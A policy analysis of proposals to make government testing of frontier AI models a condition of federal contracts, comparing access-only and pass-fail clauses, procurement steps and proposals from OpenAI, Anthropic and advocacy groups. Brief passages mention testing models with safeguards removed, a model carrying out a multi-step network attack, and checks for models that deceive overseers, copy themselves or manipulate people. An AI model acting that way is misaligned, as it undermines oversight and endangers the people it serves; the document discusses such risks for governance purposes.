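# Testing access or a pass mark: what federal AI contracts should require of frontier models

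## What a testing condition in a federal AI contract would require

The United States government tests some of the most capable artificial intelligence models before their developers release them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, does much of this work and has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These companies build frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. CAISI tests for abilities that could endanger national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

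Several proposals would turn voluntary testing into a condition of federal AI contracts. They differ over what should follow a bad result. An access-only condition would require the developer to let the government test a model before deployment, but would attach no consequence to the results. Under a pass-fail condition, a failed test would block the contract award or bar agencies from using the model. Either condition would bind only companies that want federal business. A developer could refuse the terms and keep selling to everyone else, which it could not do if Congress made testing a legal duty.

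### CAISI and its agreements

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order, and it signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and the institute would suggest ways to make them safer. In June 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the institute would become CAISI and put more stress on innovation. By autumn 2026 the office had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President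 Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing before a model is public, further assessment after deployment, joint research, and testing in classified settings. A government spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue under updated memoranda.

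Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards. A commercial model normally refuses to write working attack code, because its developer has trained it to refuse and may have put filters around it. Testers who see only refusals learn how well the refusals work, but much less about what the model could do for someone who got past them. A contract clause that promised the government "access to the model" would therefore leave unclear which version it would get, and the version on sale and the version without safeguards can give very different results.

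CAISI tests models with other agencies through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group it convenes. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members, including the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part. Their subjects range from radiological and nuclear security to critical infrastructure, so a developer that gives CAISI access to a model may also be giving access to specialists from much of the government.

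When a test result is bad, the centre can tell the developer and the rest of the government. NIST describes the agreements as driving "voluntary product improvements", and nobody in government has publicly claimed that they give CAISI the power to stop a release. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's mission as covering voluntary agreements, unclassified evaluations and guidelines, and does not mention such a power. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the administration disclosed neither the details of the agreements nor any controls it expected to impose after a test. The agreements could therefore include a private term on holding back a dangerous model, but there is no public sign of one.

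The public learns little about the results either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the first two agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. At the end of June 2026, a letter published by Senator Budd's office (2026) cited reports that officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. CAISI's website does carry an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that month. But Z.ai published the model's weights, the numbers that make it run, so CAISI needed no agreement to examine it.

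### Executive Order 14409 and the September accord

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which opened a second route to government testing, run by different officials. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), deals mostly with defending government computer systems. Section 3 covers frontier models and gives the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST, and the order does not name CAISI.

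Section 3(a) calls for a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and for a capability threshold. The Director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, designates any model that crosses the threshold a "covered frontier model". Because only cyber capability is measured, a model that was unusually good at biology but ordinary at hacking would fall outside the definition, although CAISI's tests under its agreements also cover biological and chemical weapons. The term has no further public definition, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot work out which models qualify.

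Section 3(b) provides for a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example. The 30 days therefore count back from the release to these partners, which may come well before the model goes on general sale. Access is subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

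Under the disclaimer in section 3(c), nothing in the section may be used to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. This stops officials from treating section 3 as a source of licensing power, but it does not forbid Congress or another order from creating one. The disclaimer also does not mention government purchasing. On a plain reading, a rule that agencies may buy only tested models would not be a licensing requirement for releasing a model. A contract term that held back a model's public release would come much closer to the preclearance that section 3 does not authorise.

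The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but kept it private, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at a White House meeting that month agreed to it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders know its terms only through people briefed on it, who said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework applies only to closed models, that officials from several offices take part in the review, and that the government must keep the models in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models close to their final form. None of these reported terms ties participation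 to a federal contract.

Taking part is voluntary, but a legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' notes, suggests it may prove close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that stayed out would risk its reputation and invite national security scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service is concerned instead that a major developer could decline, leaving a gap in coverage. A contract condition would narrow that gap only for developers that sell to the government, directly or through another company.

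Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it adds commitments to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord contains no government test and creates no new regulatory requirement.

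### The steps of a federal purchase

Most federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a common rulebook that each agency supplements with its own rules. An agency that wants a year's use of an AI assistant for its staff may well buy it from a reseller or from a software firm that has built a product on another company's model. The contract binds that seller, but CAISI needs the developer's cooperation because only the developer can supply an unreleased model or one without safeguards. A testing condition therefore usually needs a flow-down, a term that obliges the prime contractor to impose the same duty on its subcontractors and suppliers.

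The purchase begins with a solicitation, the document in which the agency describes what it wants and sets out the contract terms. A testing condition belongs here, so that bidders can factor it into their prices or decide not to bid. Officials need not write a new condition for each solicitation. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an early draft clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, required contracting officers to insert the clause in every solicitation for AI capabilities.

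At the next stage, eligibility, the contracting officer must find that a bidder is "responsible", which in procurement law means able and fit to do the work. The agency can also refuse to consider any offer that doesn't meet a stated requirement. A strict access-only condition could apply at this stage, with the agency rejecting the offer if the developer has no testing agreement with CAISI. A pass-fail condition could also apply here, but only if the version on offer already has a test result.

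The agency then scores the remaining offers on price and the other factors listed in the solicitation. Testing can be one of these factors, in which case it raises a bidder's rating without being required. Procurement lawyers call such a feature a discriminator. A company that had never let CAISI test its model could still win by being cheaper or better at the job, so the pressure to accept testing depends on how much weight the agency gives it and how close the competition is.

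When an agency awards a contract, it can require the winner to certify facts in writing. Congress has restricted the use of AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek in defence and intelligence work, and Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* advises contractors to expect to certify compliance to win a contract. Signing a false certificate is risky because, under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. The same risk would apply to a certificate that "the developer has given CAISI access to this model". That claim would be fairly easy to check, unlike a claim that the model "is safe".

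For AI, the performance period, when the agency is using the product, may matter most because the model can change. An agency that bought one model in January may be running its successor by June, and a condition that applied only at award would not cover the successor. To cover both, the contract would have to require testing access again before each new version reached the agency and define how large a change makes a version new.

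When things go wrong, the government has two remaining options, suspension and termination. The contracting officer may suspend work for a time, or the agency may switch the model off while the developer repairs a fault. (Suspending work differs from the "suspension" or "debarment" of a company, which bars it from winning new contracts with any federal agency.) Termination for cause follows a contractor's breach, and lawyers negotiate hard over it. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) records that the discussion of GSA's AI clause included written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government could terminate for cause. The government can also generally terminate for convenience, without any breach, because it no longer wants what it ordered, and it then pays for the work already done.

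That last power means an agency that learned of an alarming test result could usually drop the model today, even without a testing clause in the contract. An access-only condition would make it more likely that a test result existed and that someone in government knew of it, while leaving the decision to officials. A pass-fail condition would remove some of that discretion by requiring officials to refuse or drop a model that failed, even if they wanted to keep it.

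An agency can add a new condition to its contracts quickly through a class deviation, an approved departure from the standard FAR text for a whole category of contracts. Changing the FAR itself normally takes a formal rulemaking with public comment. The current overhaul of the FAR relies on class deviations. Under the guidance described in the Commerce Department's *PM 2026-06 FAR RFO Deviation* (2025), agencies should issue their own deviations within 30 days after the council in charge of the FAR releases model text. Executive Order 14398, also issued in 2026, set a policy against doing business with contractors that engage in what it terms racially discriminatory diversity activities. GSA then approved changes to its deviations for four parts of the FAR to carry that policy into contracts. Executive Order 14409 has no comparable instruction and does not mention procurement.

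### Award, use and release

A bad test result could block the award of a contract, agencies' use of the model, or the developer's release of it to the public. Suppose a new model fails while its developer is bidding to supply the Energy Department. Under a bar on award, the developer can't win that contract, but another agency may keep using the same model under an existing contract. Under a bar on use, neither agency can run the model, though the developer might keep its contracts by supplying an older one. Neither bar stops the developer from selling the new model to the public.

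An ordinary contract condition does not bar a developer from releasing a model to the public, because it governs what the contractor delivers to the government. To bar release, the clause would have to include a promise about other customers, for instance that the developer will offer the model to nobody until CAISI has finished testing. An access-only condition can still delay release. If it requires access a set number of days before *public release*, the developer must hold the model back for that period, however well it performs. The public launch can go ahead on schedule if the clause instead requires access before *delivery to the agency*.

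Anthropic faced two of these blocks in 2026, and neither came from a CAISI test. Early in the year the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after a dispute over the Defense Department's demand to use its model for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. That order barred agencies from using the technology, but Anthropic still had other customers. In June the Commerce Department restricted access itself, sending Anthropic a letter under export-control law that required a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export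 Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Two weeks later a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal authority for the June letter plausible and the facts unclear. However the courts rule, the episode shows that the government can cut off a commercial model without any contract, and that cooperating with testers does not protect a company from this. Anthropic had been sharing models with the government since 2024.

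### Whether any contract requires CAISI access yet

As of early December 2026, no federal contract is publicly known to require a developer to give CAISI access to a model, and no standard clause imposes this requirement. Agencies do not publish every contract, especially for classified work, so an unpublished contract could include it.

The order that Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework, not the requirement some observers had expected. That spring Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had spoken of an order under which new AI systems would reach the public only after they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* said that if such an order came, contractors would face a formal evaluation requirement in federal AI purchases.

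The closest link between CAISI and federal purchasing is a memorandum of understanding that it signed with GSA in March 2026. The memorandum concerns USAi, a GSA platform where agencies can try out and adopt AI systems. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI helps GSA and other agencies develop ways to measure how well a system performs in their real work and how secure it is. The plans include guidelines for "pre-deployment assessments", which here means checks before an agency puts a system into service. The developer may have been selling the system for months by then. The memorandum helps buyers compare products but does not require vendors to submit anything.

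GSA's AI clause, in force since 19 October 2026, is meant to protect government data. The duties set out in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* include giving 72-hour notice of a material violation and passing requirements down to certain subcontractors, but not a test by CAISI. The Pentagon is working on something closer to a purchasing test. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 calls for a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and testing procedures, by June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The Defense Department will decide whether that framework draws on CAISI's results or requires developers to hand over models before release.

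## The case for requiring access and nothing more

A developer may know weeks before launch that its new model can break into computer networks, while the small businesses and local governments that attackers could use it against have no warning. Supporters of access-only testing want the government to examine the model during those weeks so that it can help defenders prepare. The government can do this without the power to stop the launch.

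### The "kick the tires" proposal

In May 2026, newspapers reported that the White House was considering a review system that would give the government "first access" to powerful new models. Anthropic had just held back its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours. Ball and Frazier (2026) proposed a voluntary alternative in *Kicking the Tires*. Dean Ball had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, and Kevin Frazier directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas.

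Under their process, a developer that has a model with materially new capabilities gives it to CAISI two or three weeks before general release. CAISI then runs objective evaluations that it has disclosed publicly. If CAISI concludes that the model would expose critical infrastructure, public bodies or private companies to attack, it immediately tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

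CISA's director then decides whether a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", a test from the Homeland Security Act. A significant incident is one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations or the economy, or to the public's confidence, civil liberties, health or safety. If the director finds the test is met, CISA can draw on the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to pay for vulnerability assessments, malware analysis, threat hunting and network protection for public and private organisations. Meanwhile the developer can release the model on schedule. Defenders learn from CAISI's finding what to prepare for, without anyone having to rule on whether the model is fit for sale.

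The weakest step may be the legal test. Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a model like Mythos would probably meet it, because even a couple of dozen criminals with it could do widespread economic damage. But the Act requires a *specific* incident that is *imminent*, and a general ability to hack is hard to describe in those terms before anyone has used it. A cautious director could relay CAISI's warning and still decide that the money was unavailable.

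Developers would have reasons to take part. Ball and Frazier imagine a company releasing a capable model days before the November elections, and politicians then claiming that someone used it to tamper with the results. A company that had skipped federal testing would find that claim hard to answer. They also argue that developers would prefer a short, fixed window at CAISI to a compulsory review of every model. Ball and Frazier doubt, however, that the President could lawfully impose such a review. The most likely legal basis, the Defense Production Act, lets the government gather information from industry, but they find no clear power in it to make a developer hand over a model.

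### What changes when a contract makes it compulsory

A contract term would turn voluntary access into a duty for companies that sell to the government. It would also largely avoid Ball and Frazier's concern about whether the President has the legal authority to order a company to submit a model, because an agency that writes a contract is only choosing what to buy.

Requiring access would also remove one reason for developers to offer more than the minimum. Ball and Frazier told them that a voluntary scheme was the best way to avoid a mandatory one. Once access is a contractual duty, a developer may provide only what the contract requires, so the drafter has to specify details that companies and CAISI can now settle between themselves, such as which version CAISI receives and for how long.

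The hardest choice is whether to count the window back from public release or from delivery to the agency. The proposal is meant to warn everyone, and a warning helps a town's water utility only if it arrives before the model is public. Serving that purpose requires counting back from public release, even though a federal purchasing contract would then delay sales to everyone else.

### OpenAI's blueprint

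OpenAI wants Congress to make testing compulsory for the most capable models, whether or not their developers sell to the government. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which OpenAI published on 2 June 2026, proposes that Congress first give CAISI a permanent legal footing, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, it would have to evaluate these models before public release, examining what each model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains in the system as deployed. Later versions would need a new evaluation only if they crossed set thresholds.

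CAISI could recommend fixes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and its response to them. Congress would set a deadline, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took the same position to Washington that week. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, he asked for more money and more scientists for the Commerce Department's testing, and urged lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal sign-off. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this position, since a federal veto could delay its products. It also wants predictability. The government had tested models before finishing its testing framework, and in *The US is advancing AI safety through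 state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked for a "consistent and repeatable approach".

In a separate passage on federal purchasing, the blueprint recommends that agencies prohibit the use of any frontier AI system on government-owned systems and devices unless it has undergone a "recognized safety evaluation". It also recommends that, in sensitive settings, agencies refuse to buy products and services that rely on an unevaluated frontier model. The evaluation should cover the system as deployed, with its safeguards and controls, not just the underlying model.

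A developer would therefore need to have a chatbot evaluated before selling it to an agency. At least for sensitive work, a software firm that builds on another company's model would need to know which model it was using and whether anyone had evaluated it. Neither company would need a particular result. OpenAI proposes no standard that a system must reach, though it writes that trusted evaluations help ensure that government systems meet "appropriate security and safety standards". This passage also doesn't require testing before public release, so a developer could launch a system in January, have it evaluated in February and sell it to agencies in March.

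The passage leaves open who would recognise an evaluation, so a private tester's work might count. If CAISI runs late, the developer could release its model to the public without penalty, but agencies would have to keep it off their machines unless another recognised tester had evaluated it. OpenAI doesn't discuss this case, or whether losing federal customers would count as a penalty.

Two weeks later, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a detailed critique, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Khan argued that federal purchasing is one of the blueprint's more enforceable tools, because the government fully controls what it buys and needs no new authority. But agencies do not yet have a recognised evaluation to rely on. Khan warned that if only the largest developers could get one, the rule could in effect require agencies to buy from a short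 list of incumbents.

### Why stop at access

The case for requiring only access depends partly on information being useful to people who cannot block a release. Network defenders can patch software before attackers get a new tool. An agency that knows a model's weaknesses can limit what its staff use it for, and Congress can see how quickly capabilities are growing. This argument is most convincing for hacking, where a few weeks' notice lets defenders fix some vulnerabilities. It is less convincing for biology, where three weeks is far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. Khan similarly criticizes OpenAI's plan because, in the worst cases, publishing a finding doesn't prevent the release that the evaluator warned against, and holding the developer liable afterwards doesn't undo the harm.

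Information also has to reach someone who will use it. Ball's essay *What Should Be Done*, self-published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in late June 2026, said that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared and could not even communicate with other agencies. Sources quoted in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said that testing had continued as usual, but the article found that CAISI's evaluations seemed to have had little influence on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models. On either account, the handover from CAISI to CISA that the May proposal depends on is far from certain. A contract with the developer can't fix this, because the problem is inside the government.

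Another reason to attach no penalty is that testers need the developer's help as well as its model. The developer's engineers know which instructions get the most out of the model, where the safeguards are weak and what went wrong in internal tests. If a bad result could lose the company a contract, its lawyers would have good reason to hold back anything the contract didn't explicitly require. With no penalty, the company risks less by being frank, and it may hear about a flaw from CAISI before a customer finds it.

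Ball and Frazier come close to this argument when they write that CISA must protect what developers share as carefully as it protects reports from private security researchers, or developers may conclude that cooperation leads to leaks. But their concern is secrecy, and a company could fear leaks whether or not the test had a pass mark. There is more direct support in current practice. According to NIST, developers already hand over models with weakened safeguards, and there is no publicly known penalty for what the testers find. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because there is no pass-fail contract to compare. A contract can also demand a version without safeguards, while it is much harder to write a term that makes an engineer volunteer what worries them about the model.

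The argument from candour is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own plan, which calls for publishing the findings. Published findings can embarrass a developer, put off customers and help someone who later sues. If penalties make developers guarded, publicity should too, so a supporter who cares most about candour would probably want the results kept confidential. OpenAI chose publication because, with no veto, it is one of the few ways left to hold a developer to account.

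Some supporters worry less about the test than about the officials who would use the result. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, Loesel (2026) argues that if a finished model can't earn revenue until the government approves it, officials can demand something in return for approval. They might start by asking for proof that the model won't help anyone build a cyber weapon, and a later administration could ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel's example is China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended registration, with security assessments, to public generative AI services in 2023. Regulators then began withholding approval until a model satisfied them on ideology as well as safety.

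This history is a problem for the remedy Loesel prefers, Ball and Frazier's voluntary testing. Loesel says China's licensing system grew out of a light registration duty. A duty to give access could grow in the same way. Ball came to think that something similar had already happened in Washington. The June essay in Hyperdimensional describes the executive order's voluntary testing as licensing in all but name, with requirements that nobody knew. A White House official rejected that view in July, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". Leaving a veto out of a contract evidently doesn't guarantee that officials won't exercise one some other way.

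Loesel was also writing about a review of every public release, where a refusal would cut a developer off from all its customers. A developer that failed a test under a federal contract would lose only its federal sales, so officials would have less leverage unless the company depended heavily on government work.

### A model clause

An agency that accepted these arguments could write its condition in two sentences:

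> For each frontier model first released after award and supplied under this contract, the Contractor shall ensure that CAISI has continuous access to both the version intended for release and a version with its safeguards removed. This access shall begin at least 21 days before public release or delivery to the agency, whichever is earlier. No finding from CAISI's testing, and no delay in completing it, shall be a breach of this contract, a ground for terminating it for cause, or a reason to postpone release or delivery.

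The 21 days match the upper end of Ball and Frazier's window. The words "shall ensure" put resellers and software firms in breach if the developer fails to provide access, so they would need to put the same duty in their contracts with the developer. The clause covers only models released after the award because nobody can give advance access to a product already on sale. For the model that the agency buys on the first day, the agency would have to ask in the solicitation whether CAISI had been given access. CAISI gets both versions because their results can differ widely. The contract would also need to define "frontier model", or the parties would argue about which products the clause covered.

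The contractor would breach the clause if the developer gave CAISI access only ten days before launch, supplied only the version with safeguards, cut off access halfway through, or released a materially different version from the one it showed CAISI. The contractor would still comply fully if CAISI found that the model could write working attack code and the developer ignored every recommendation and released it on the 22nd day.

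If a developer did not provide access in time, the contract could let the agency suspend its own use of the model until CAISI had had its 21 days. The developer would then face a consequence for withholding access, whatever the test showed. Written notice and a chance to correct the breach, a common step before termination for cause, would not help much. By the time the developer handed over the model, the public might already have it, and defenders would have lost their warning.

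The second sentence does not limit the agency's right to terminate for convenience, so a developer could still lose the contract over an alarming result and would be only partly protected for being candid. Few agencies would give up that right, since they could then be stuck with a model they knew to be dangerous.

### Whether CAISI could finish in time

Under both OpenAI's plan and the model clause, the developer can go ahead when the time runs out, even if testing is incomplete. Khan argues that OpenAI's gate therefore "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The gate constrains developers least when CAISI is busiest, for example when several developers finish new models in the same month. Khan calls this a mandate "whose failure mode is automatic permission", and regards it as closer to a disclosure duty combined with a government red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

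CAISI had little capacity to spare in 2026. Transformer put its funding for the year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Britain's AI Security Institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. One bill in Congress would raise CAISI's budget to $20 million. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, but by July it had little chance of passing in that Congress. Even $100 million might not be enough, because in Khan's view the main shortages are of experts, whom AI companies can pay far more, and of secure facilities for classified work. The computing power to run the tests is comparatively cheap.

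Khan suggests either funding CAISI to match its workload or changing what happens when it misses a deadline, for instance by giving it a time-limited extension. The model clause might allow CAISI one 14-day extension if it explained in writing what it still had to test. CAISI would still have no veto, but the developer would lose the control over its launch date that OpenAI's deadline was meant to protect.

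Missed deadlines do less damage to Ball and Frazier's scheme than to OpenAI's. If CAISI discovers on the tenth day that a model can break into corporate networks, it can warn CISA that afternoon, even if half its tests haven't been run. OpenAI wants a fuller account of the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and an unfinished evaluation may leave out an important part of it.

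Khan and Ball disagree about who should carry out the assessments. Khan thinks the government could do so itself because there are only about five frontier developers, and perhaps faster than it could build up a market of private assessors. Ball doubts that agencies can pay enough or move quickly enough. In the June essay in Hyperdimensional, which disclosed a future job at OpenAI, Ball favours private auditors, licensed by the government, who would examine the company as a whole instead of each model. Ball suggests the government could encourage companies to accept these audits by buying only from certified companies. A contract with that rule would require more than access, because an auditor can refuse to certify a company.

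## The case for letting a failed test bar a sale or use

In a letter of 11 May, three weeks before President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked for more than testing access. It proposed that developers should get federal contracts only after completing the government's pre-deployment evaluation and "receiving a greenlight for release". Godoy (2026), in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, described the proposal for Reuters as a pass mark for companies, with the government withholding contracts from those that failed.

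### The greenlight letter

The condition would apply only to large developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the previous 12 months on computing power to train frontier models, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI products and services. Affiliated companies would count together, so a developer couldn't escape the rule by splitting itself up. Brad Carson, the group's president, preferred a threshold based on the company because a system's abilities now come partly from computing power and from the software around the model, so a threshold based on the model alone could soon be out of date. However, a small developer that trained a dangerous model cheaply would fall outside the rule.

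Reviewers would test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Carson also suggested checking whether it deceives its overseers, copies itself, automates AI research or manipulates people. Testing under Executive Order 14409 is much narrower, covering only cyber capability.

Carson did not say what result would earn a greenlight, or who would give it. NIST and CAISI would write the test methods and benchmarks, and CAISI would have "at a minimum, a technical-advisory role", so someone else could make the decision. In time, Congress would create an enforcement office in the Commerce Department that could impose civil penalties.

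The letter is more specific about preventing abuse. If an agency was in a lawsuit, a contract dispute or an enforcement action against a developer, its staff would recuse themselves from reviewing that developer's models. Under this rule, Defense Department staff could not have reviewed Anthropic's models while the company was suing the department. The government would publish its methods and findings, apart from trade secrets and dangerous details. Congress would receive classified reports, and its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, could inspect the process. But the recusal rule covers only the reviewers, so the officials who decide whether to buy could still work for the agency in the dispute.

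The group wanted the approval process to be public as well as strict. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter objecting to the secrecy of the White House's testing framework. The signatories saw in the framework "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public", and warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

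Because Carson's condition includes the words "for release", it reaches well beyond the government's own purchases. If reviewers refused a greenlight and the developer launched the model to the public anyway, an agency could protect itself by not buying that model. Under the condition, the developer would also lose the federal contract, and perhaps its contracts for older models, since the thresholds apply to companies. The developer could still launch and accept that loss, so the condition is not a ban, though it might work like one for a company with large defence contracts.

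### Proposals to block release directly

Other groups share Carson's reasoning but want the government to block dangerous releases outright, whoever the customers are.

Humans First, a conservative group, sent Trump a letter in May 2026 asking for mandatory testing and government approval of AI models before deployment. Its more than 60 signatories included the former White House adviser Steve Bannon and many pastors. They compared AI models with nuclear materials, which the government strictly controls, and with aviation systems, which "undergo rigorous certification" (Washington Examiner, *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*, 2026). According to Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release*, they wanted an executive order, so their plan did not depend on Congress. The plan had little support inside the White House, where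 Axios reported that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval.

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) asks Congress to require vetting of models and bar the public release of any that fail. Either CAISI or government-licensed private auditors would do the vetting. Sexton admits that a government agency could be slow and that the White House could interfere with it, while private auditors would depend on fees from the companies they audit and find it harder to get classified information. Sexton also complains that the FRONTIER Act, a bill that relies on such auditors, never requires anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked.

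Sexton's best argument is that a written standard would limit officials as well as developers. The government already cuts off models when it wants to, as it did in June with Anthropic's Fable 5, and developers can't tell in advance what will lead to a cutoff. Loesel worries that a power of approval gives officials leverage, but on Sexton's argument a written standard would reduce the leverage they already have. The argument applies to contracts too, because an agency can already drop a model for convenience without giving a technical reason. But the standard has to be specific. Sexton wants reviewers to answer the question "Is this model safe to release?", which is so broad that an official with a grudge could find plenty of reasons to say no.

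Anthropic published its own proposal on 10 June, eight days after OpenAI argued against giving testers a veto. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to aeroplanes and wants regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would have to test the models, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that fell short.

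The framework itself is more tentative, offering a range of options and suggesting that lawmakers could begin with a lighter approach (Anthropic, 2026). That approach would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that worsens the other three. They would publish the results and regularly hire an independent evaluator to review them.

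An "Agency", which Anthropic does not name, would then read the documents and look for any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent enough or not qualified.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed and with their safeguards working, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

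A developer could therefore fail without anyone finding its model dangerous. For any such violation, the Agency could seek a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected it. In extreme cases, the Agency could require the developer to restrict a model already in use. Developers could also face fines for deploying models with poorly controlled risks.

Anthropic suggests several limits on this power. The Agency might have to ask a court to impose the penalty, and it might be forbidden to act on its own assessment of risk. Under the second limit, a worrying result from CAISI's own testers would not be enough for a ban unless CAISI was the evaluator, a role Anthropic thinks a government body could eventually take on.

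The framework is also looser than the aviation comparison suggests. An airliner needs its certificate before it carries passengers, but Anthropic does not require the evaluator to finish before a model launches, nor does it give a figure for "significant risk". An agency that wanted to copy the test into a contract would have to add a deadline and a pass mark.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules it proposes. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds would exempt small competitors, but a company approaching those thresholds would face costs that Anthropic could more easily afford.

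### The buyer's right to refuse

A government department that orders a lorry can send it back if the brakes fail inspection, and nobody would call that regulating the lorry trade. Supporters of a pass-fail condition can argue that the government has the same right with AI, and in one respect it already uses that right.

FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok* (August 2025) quotes GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, on how the agency chose models for its own platform: "We approve model families based on their passing of these evaluation sets." Testers ran each model with no standing instructions, then with normal ones, and then with hostile ones. They measured how well it performed and resisted attack, and whether it produced hate speech. A safety board then considered whether the results met its standards. GSA needed no new law to do this, and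 a developer that failed could still sell to other customers.

Whitman's team was looking for faults that would hurt the agency using the model. CAISI's national security tests often measure how much a model could help an attacker instead. A model that is very good at finding security holes isn't defective for an agency that wants to find holes in its own systems. Refusing it on those grounds would mean rejecting a product that suits the agency because other customers might misuse it.

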